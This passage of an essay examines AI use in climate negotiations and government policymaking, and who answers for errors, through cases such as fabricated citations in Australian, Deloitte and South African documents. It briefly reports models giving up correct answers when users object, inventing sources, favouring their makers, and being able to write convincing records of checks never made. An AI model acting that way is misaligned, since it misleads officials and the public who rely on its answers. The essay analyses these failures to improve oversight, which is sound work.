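Models have the same weakness on factual questions. A report by UNESCO and University College London, discussed at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, found that models answered 90 per cent of climate questions correctly but might back away from settled facts when users objected. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that they made more mistakes in less widely used languages. If users objected to every answer, and a model gave up one in five of its correct answers without correcting any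 mistakes, its accuracy would fall from 90 to 72 per cent. Summit delegates routinely raise objections, so a chatbot is poorly suited to settling disputes between them.

The organisers of a UN-backed initiative also published priorities on AI and climate information at COP31. They want AI companies to assess how their systems affect that information and publish the findings, and they quote the UN panel's warning that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text". The priorities, as described in allAfrica's *New Initiative Targets AI and Reliable Climate Change Information*, mostly concern what the public hears, not text that delegations put into a draft decision.

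### Exclusion, an annex or review

Russia's position comes closest to excluding AI completely. Read literally, a ban on references to AI would rule out a sentence about data centres' electricity use, and perhaps any study that used machine learning to analyse satellite images, which is now common in climate science. Russia presumably meant that nobody should cite AI as an authority. That narrower rule is sound, because a chatbot's answer is not evidence for a claim, and an author who believes the claim can look for a study that supports it.

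Excluding every text written with any AI help is harder to defend. The UN Environment Programme's guidance lists help for people who are not native English speakers among the benefits of AI, so a total ban would disadvantage them most. It would also give authors a reason to hide their use of AI.

An assessment body could instead print AI output in an annex, with the prompts and a warning label. This makes sense when the output itself is the subject. For example, a chapter on public information might reproduce five chatbots' answers about sea-level rise next to experts' corrections. For ordinary claims, an annex is a bad compromise because the body would be publishing claims under its name without having checked them. If the AI invented a figure, a journalist could correctly attribute it to "an annex to a UN report".

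Admission after review means that an author adopts the claim, traces it to its sources and personally rates the evidence. The tree paragraph might then shrink to one low-confidence sentence about one city. This takes time, and an author who knows the subject might have written the paragraph faster without help. But an IPCC report can take three to four years, and although the company may have withdrawn the model by then, readers can still look up the studies.

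It therefore seems best to review claims that a model suggests and to ban citing the model as their source. The IPCC's rule for its cities report is stricter, since it bans AI-written assessment text even after checking. That is reasonable for conclusions and confidence ratings, where readers rely on the experts' own judgement. The ban matters less for a factual sentence whose sources an author has read.

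Summits rarely have time for such a review. A delegation that wants to rely on an AI analysis could circulate it a few weeks beforehand, with the prompts, the sources and the name of an official who will defend it, so that other governments' experts can examine it. Anything a chatbot produces during the talks would count only as the delegation's own argument. Robots could still appear at press conferences, provided the organisers announce in advance which answers people scripted.

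## Who answers for what an AI system tells policymakers

When a delegation names an official to defend an AI analysis, other governments have someone to question. If the analysis proves wrong, they may want more from that official than an explanation. Answering for a statement involves four duties: to explain it, to correct it, to face a sanction if somebody was at fault, and to compensate anyone it harmed. These duties may fall to different people, and sometimes nobody is responsible for a particular duty.

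### What a machine can't do

A chatbot can give reasons for its answer on request, and a clerk can check whether they are sound arguments, but they may not describe how the model reached that answer. The chatbot has no information about why the submitter asked the question or why a committee decided to publish the reply.

An AI system can write a correction in seconds. But correcting a public record means withdrawing the false version and telling the people who relied on it, and only someone with authority over the record can order that. Even if the model admits an error in one conversation, it may give the same false answer to the next user.

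Sanctions work by making someone lose something they value. A language model has no salary, licence or career to lose. A company can withdraw or retrain it, which may reduce errors, but the company and its customers bear the loss. A model also cannot pay compensation, because it owns nothing.

### The four candidates

| | Explain | Correct | Bear a sanction | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Knows the prompt and what they checked | Can withdraw or replace the text | Can lose fees, reputation or a licence | Can refund a client, but the law may block claims by others |
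| Official who relied on it | Knows why they believed it | Can amend their own advice | Can lose their job | Seldom pays personally |
| Institution that published it | Knows how it passed review | Controls the record | Answers to voters and courts | Has money, but often legal protection too |
| Developer | Knows how it trained and tested the model | Can change the model but not the document | Answers to regulators and courts | Has money, but usually disclaims responsibility |

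The person who submitted a claim is usually the first person to ask about it. On the assurance view, anyone who presents a chatbot's claim as her own has vouched for it. Lawyers' regulators reason similarly. A British tribunal struck off a lawyer who had a criminal conviction and had filed false citations, and it would have done so for the citations alone. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal* explains that the tribunal did not need to decide whether AI had produced the citations, because the duty not to mislead was the same either way.

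American government lawyers have faced sanctions too. Mondaq's *More Than A Fine* (2026) reports that one in North Carolina lost his job and received a public reprimand over a brief with invented quotations. ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's ethics office revealed in November 2026 that it had referred two of the department's lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI. These sanctions are effective partly because lawyers, unlike a trade association's policy officer, need a licence to work.

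A decision may be at risk if the official who made it relied on AI text. South Africa's Labour Court halted a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees because it could not verify several judgments that the hearing's chairperson had cited. The municipality argued that the legal principles he relied on were sound anyway. The judge disagreed and said "the ruling cannot stand" if an AI assistant had generated the citations, according to ITWeb's *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*. The court had not established that AI was the source, but the chairperson had passed up a chance to explain.

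### Audit firms that could not sue

In 2023 four accounting academics urged an Australian parliamentary inquiry to consider splitting up the big four consultancy firms. Part of their submission came from Google Bard, a chatbot that one of them, James Guthrie, had started using that week. The Guardian's *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms* (2023) reports that Bard invented a wage-theft scandal involving KPMG and the retailer 7-Eleven, after which several KPMG partners supposedly resigned. Bard also produced a claim that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed building company, were suing Deloitte over its audits. Deloitte never audited Probuild, though it had been the company's administrator, according to Information Age.

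The firms could not sue for defamation because of parliamentary privilege, which protects what people say in parliamentary proceedings from legal action. The rule goes back to England's Bill of Rights of 1689, and Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 applies it to documents people submit to committees. It protects false statements as well as true ones because an employee who reports fraud at a large firm may be unable to prove it in court and could not afford to try. Someone who repeated the accusations as fact in a newspaper column would not have the same protection.

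That left the firms to ask for a correction. Deloitte's general counsel wrote to the Senate listing the errors, and KPMG wrote to the academics' employers. Guthrie took the blame and apologised. In a revised submission, his co-authors attributed the errors to his use of Bard. This version was to replace the original on the inquiry's website, without the false sections. Guthrie maintained that the group's recommendations still mattered. They might well be good, but the academics had used the invented scandals as evidence for them, so the case for them was now weaker.

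Senator Richard Colbeck later described what appears to be the same case to colleagues. He said that secretariats' capacity to check such things was "clearly limited", and that the falsehoods were discovered only after publication, when the accused party complained. It bothered him that the accused then had to go through a process to establish that the events had never happened. The Senate's clerk, Richard Pye, said that the text had seemed plausible and that staff did not routinely use software to spot AI content, according to iTnews. He also warned against dismissing AI-assisted submissions out of hand.

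Guthrie explained the errors and helped to correct them, but neither The Guardian nor Information Age reports any formal penalty or any payment to the firms. In such cases, the Senate could treat as contempt any evidence that a witness does not believe on reasonable grounds to be true, and a few days' experience with a chatbot is hardly reasonable grounds. But punishing someone who apologised promptly might deter other academics from giving evidence. Committees would probably do more good by sending serious accusations to the organisations concerned before publishing them. That would take a week or two, and committees would need to make exceptions where advance warning could expose a whistleblower.

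### Deloitte's partial refund

Deloitte itself later produced a report with invented sources, this time under contract. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the firm to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The report cost A$439,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). It cited papers that do not exist and included the invented court quotation that Paoli describes.

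The Department of Finance (2025) released a letter in which Deloitte explained what had happened. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" citations. The letter mentions the department's consent only for the code analysis. Asking a model to complete a citation is risky because it will supply a plausible title or page number even when it doesn't have the real one.

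Everyone on the team had received training in responsible AI use, including the need to check outputs against sources. Staff reviewed the outputs and corrected some errors but missed others, which the firm discovered only after the Australian Financial Review asked about four of the references.

Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22 per cent of the price. The employment department said that the substance and the recommendations stood. A critic quoted by RealKM (2025) replied that nobody could trust the recommendations when an AI had done the core analysis without disclosure. The letter partly supports him, since the department knew about the code analysis but readers of the original report did not. The false footnotes show that the team's review could miss errors. That doesn't mean the code analysis was wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to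 recheck part of it by hand.

The refund compensated only the department. Deloitte had no contract with the scholars whom the report credited with work they never wrote, or with the welfare recipients whose penalties the system determines.

The Department of Finance has since changed its contract templates for consultants. An agency can now refuse any use of AI, or consent after the supplier describes which systems it will use and how. The Department of Finance says a supplier with consent may use only approved systems, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records. In Deloitte's case, the approval rule might have helped most, because the employment department would have learned about the citation tool beforehand. The quality check would have added little, since Deloitte already had one.

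Australia also has model AI clauses for government contracts, but the law firm Mallesons points out that they require a supplier to provide records only while it is using AI to deliver the service. That duty might already have ended when the newspaper questioned Deloitte's references, seven weeks after the date of the report. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador changed its procurement rules after false citations appeared in two reports, one of them by Deloitte Canada. Bidders must now say whether they intend to use AI, and the province can audit that use, according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

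### South Africa's draft AI policy

In South Africa, the government itself published false references in a draft national AI policy. Its communications department released the draft on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet had approved it. Two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that some of the academic sources were fictitious. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reproduces a letter that lists six of them, including a paper on AI law supposedly published in the South African Journal of Philosophy.

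The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced on 26 April that he was withdrawing the draft. He said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). Cabinet did not approve the withdrawal until June (SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026)). The official notice is dated 12 June, two days after the original deadline for public comments (ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026)).

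Moyo (2026), in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, reports that the department suspended two officials while it investigated and did not name them. South Africa's home affairs department had just suspended two of its own staff over false references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration, according to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026).

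Members of parliament worried that the two communications officials might be scapegoats for the department's lack of oversight. The department's director-general told them that staff had used ChatGPT to edit the document and that suspension did not imply guilt, according to ITWeb's *MPs question minister’s handling of revised AI policy*. Malatsi accepted that nobody on his side had checked each reference. He later said that his office had examined the substance closely but assumed officials would declare any reliance on AI, according to iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

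A minister shouldn't have to look up references himself, but he can require someone to do it before he signs. One of the false sources is numbered 56 in the letter. If the list had 60 entries and six were false, a random check of 20 would have had a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. The check would take 40 minutes at two minutes per reference.

Malatsi also said that relying on AI in research and drafting is unethical only when people don't declare it. This standard is too low. Declaring the use of AI might have prompted someone to check the references, but the six papers would still not have existed.

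When the committee met on 17 November, the department had still not given parliament the full account it had promised. The acting director-general was at a technology festival, and the deputy responsible for the policy told members she had no mandate to lead the delegation. The committee's chair said members were asking who was running the department (iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). An expert panel is now meant to authenticate the new draft's references (iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*).

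### A named owner and a separate checker

Helming and Marsh's guidelines for AlgorithmWatch are meant to settle in advance who will give the explanation. Whenever a chatbot could influence a document's argument, the team names one owner, who must be someone doing the work. A second person, a specialist or someone more senior, checks how the owner used the chatbot. The owner answers three questions in a short record.

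1. Which parts of the work did the chatbot shape, and what did it add to them?
2. Which of its suggestions did the team adopt, and which did the team doubt or use only as a starting point for more research?
3. Where the choice of framing or options mattered, did the team look at alternatives, and how?

If the record doesn't satisfy the checker, the owner has to do more work. From time to time the whole team reviews a sample of documents and records to look for repeated problems, such as a group of people that the chatbot keeps leaving out.

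Helming and Marsh warn that when several reviewers share a document, each may assume that the others will catch its problems. Suppose one careful reviewer would catch 80 per cent of serious errors. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would catch 96 per cent (1 − 0.2²). But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only half, together they would catch 75 per cent, fewer than the one careful reviewer.

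Fourie and colleagues propose a more general set of principles for policymakers, called CRAFT: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means deciding what the model is for, choosing it deliberately and staying able to do the work without it. Rigour means treating everything the model produces as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources. Accountability means that a specific person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Fairness means finding out whom the model has under-represented and looking elsewhere for their views. Transparency means disclosing how the team used the model.

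Fourie and colleagues argue that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. This seems right, because an official who could not have done the analysis without the model, and who never checked it, can't defend the result even if they accept the blame for it.

Both procedures are proposals that deal mainly with the duty to explain. Neither provides for correcting a document that thousands of people have already read, or for compensating anyone it harmed. A department that adopts them could add two things to the owner's record: who would issue a correction and who received the document.

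Naming an owner also carries the risk the South African members had in mind. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over the system. A junior official with one afternoon to check a 300-page draft is in that position. It would be fairer to let owners refuse to sign, and to hold the manager who set the deadline responsible if the owner has no time to check.

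### Why checkers accept wrong answers

Even a checker with enough time may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Much of the best evidence of this comes from medicine, where researchers can compare people's answers with a known diagnosis.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

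Training in AI may not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the rest.

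Management consulting is closer to policy work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. To solve it, the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84 per cent of those working without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had a short introduction to using it. The introduction may have made consultants too confident in the tool.

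Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), however, showed 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found them no more likely to follow the algorithm. The study took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in child-benefit cases, which may have made the civil servants wary. But two earlier experiments with members of the public gave the same result. People may defer to advice in general, in which case a department should also worry about deference to its human experts. The finding doesn't remove the risk in checking a chatbot's draft, because a reviewer who trusts the draft as much as an expert's advice may still approve its errors.

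### What makes a check more than a signature

A checker is less likely to follow a wrong answer if she has formed her own view first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's help. In some versions, participants had to wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the suggestion immediately with an explanation, but they still accepted some. They also liked these versions least, so staff under pressure will probably skip such a step unless a manager insists.

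The checker also needs time. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that staff's capacity to review AI text should limit how much of it an agency produces. If careful reading takes six minutes a page, one official can check 60 pages in a six-hour day. If she signs off a 300-page draft that evening, she approves 240 pages she hasn't checked.

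She also needs to know the subject. One test is to ask her which fact, if false, would overturn the recommendation. Someone who can't name one has probably judged the draft by how convincing it sounds. Helming and Marsh recommend sending such work to an expert or, if there isn't one, stating how the team verified the claims that mattered.

They also suggest that nobody approve a document without a minimal record of the prompts, the checks and what changed. This record is easy to fake, because a chatbot can write a convincing account of checks that nobody made. So the checker should pick one decision from the record and ask the owner to defend it in person, without notes.

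A department can also test its checkers by looking for long runs of drafts approved without changes. If one draft in ten needs a change, a careful checker would approve 50 in a row unchanged only about once in 200 times (0.9⁵⁰). A manager who finds such a run should ask about it, although the drafts may simply have been good. A more direct test is to plant a few known errors in drafts, count how many the checker finds, and remove any that the checker missed before anyone relies on the text.

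### Access to officials' chatbot logs

These records help the public only if someone outside the department can see them. When New Scientist first asked for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, his department refused because the history mixed personal and official use. It granted a narrower request for what he had typed in his official role. He had asked ChatGPT about small businesses and podcasts, and had asked it to explain terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter".

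The log showed what Kyle asked and what ChatGPT answered, but not whether any of it affected a decision. The public still learned more from it than Germans learned about their digital minister, whose ministry denied that he had used chatbots in his official role. A minister who uses a chatbot on his own phone to organise his thoughts about a bill could call that private use. But Britain's information regulator already treats official business in a private email account as subject to freedom-of-information law, and there seems to be no good reason to treat a chatbot account differently.

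Local officials' logs can be public too. In 2025 the broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington state.

The case against releasing everything is serious. Ministers need to explore bad ideas before they reject them, and British law has a disclosure exemption for policy that is still being developed. An official who asks for the best arguments against her own minister's bill is doing what AlgorithmWatch recommends, but the prompt would make an embarrassing headline. If officials expect immediate publication, they may stop asking such questions or move to accounts that nobody can search.

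No one can tell whether an official asked a leading question without seeing the prompt, so a department that deletes its logs can't check even its own officials. It therefore seems best to require departments to keep every official log, and to release those that shaped a policy once the government has announced its decision.

### Reasons for rules drafted with AI

American agencies have a stricter duty to explain. When a federal agency makes a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and give reasons for the final rule. Courts can strike down a rule if the reasoning is inadequate. They judge the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so an agency that publishes a model's weak argument can't replace it with a better one in court.

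Agencies are already using AI in this process. Ascher cites reports that the Department of Transportation has been planning to use Google's Gemini to write proposed rules, and notes that other agencies are developing tools to sort and categorise comments.

Using a model to summarise comments on a rule carries a particular legal risk, because an agency must respond to every significant comment. Suppose that 60 of the thousands of comments are significant, and the model has a 98 per cent chance of including each one in its summary. If the misses are independent, it has a 70 per cent chance of omitting at least one (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Staff could find the missing comment by reading them all, but then the model would save them no work. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model where verifying its output takes as much effort as doing the work. To measure quality, Ascher suggests running the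 model on comments from past rules and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis.

Ascher leaves open whether rules drafted this way comply with administrative law. It is unclear whether reasons count as the agency's own if a model wrote them and an official only signed them. In 1936 the Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the court discouraged judges from questioning officials about how they had reached a decision. Someone who suspects that nobody read an AI-drafted rule may therefore struggle to prove it, unless the agency's logs show that an official approved it too soon after the model finished to have read it.

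### Whether the developer should pay

So far the developer has had no duties. Google paid nothing for what Bard made up, as far as the press accounts show, and Deloitte refunded its client out of its own fee. Some people will think this unfair, because the developer knows most about a model's weaknesses, can make an error less common for millions of users at once, and profits from the model's use. Liability would give it a stronger reason to test the model before release.

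The case for developer liability is strongest for faults that a careful user can't find. A clerk can discover a fabricated citation in two minutes, but Finke and Casper had to compare many models' answers about the same news stories to discover that some models slightly favour their makers. No committee could be expected to do that before reading a briefing. Developer liability would also help people who can't sue the submitter because of privilege. But the Australian audit firms might still have failed against Google, because the 1987 Act also protects the preparation of documents for a committee.

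Developers can argue that they don't know what users will do with an answer, that they warn users to check it, and that the user decides whether to put it before a parliament. In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia accepted much of this argument. The radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI after a journalist received a false answer from ChatGPT that Walters faced an embezzlement claim. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of the company's warnings and because the journalist had not believed the answer. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to cases in which a committee believes a false answer and publishes it.

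Advice is harder still, because a court can establish that KPMG never audited a bank, but it can't easily call a recommendation for congestion pricing defective when people disagree about how much weight to give low-income commuters. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords held that someone who gives careless advice can be liable to a person who relies on it. The bank still won, because it had given its advice "without responsibility". Developers' terms of use contain similar disclaimers, though a person harmed by a model's answer may never have agreed to them. If developers faced liability for bad advice, they might make their models refuse questions about policy, and small charities that can't afford consultants would lose more from that than large companies would.

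New legislation doesn't fill much of the gap. The European Union's revised product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harms such as injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover a ruined reputation or a wasteful subsidy. IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) records that South Africa's withdrawn draft policy proposed an insurance fund that could compensate people harmed by algorithmic systems when it is uncertain who is legally liable. Such a fund could pay victims without a long court case, but if every developer contributed the same amount, careless ones would have no extra reason to improve.

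A reasonable division would hold submitters and officials responsible for errors that an ordinary check would reveal, and developers responsible for hidden faults they knew about or should have tested for. Courts may take years to settle this. A government that buys a chatbot for its own staff can settle it sooner by requiring the developer, in the contract, to disclose known faults, give notice before changing the model, and pay for losses that result from failing to do so.
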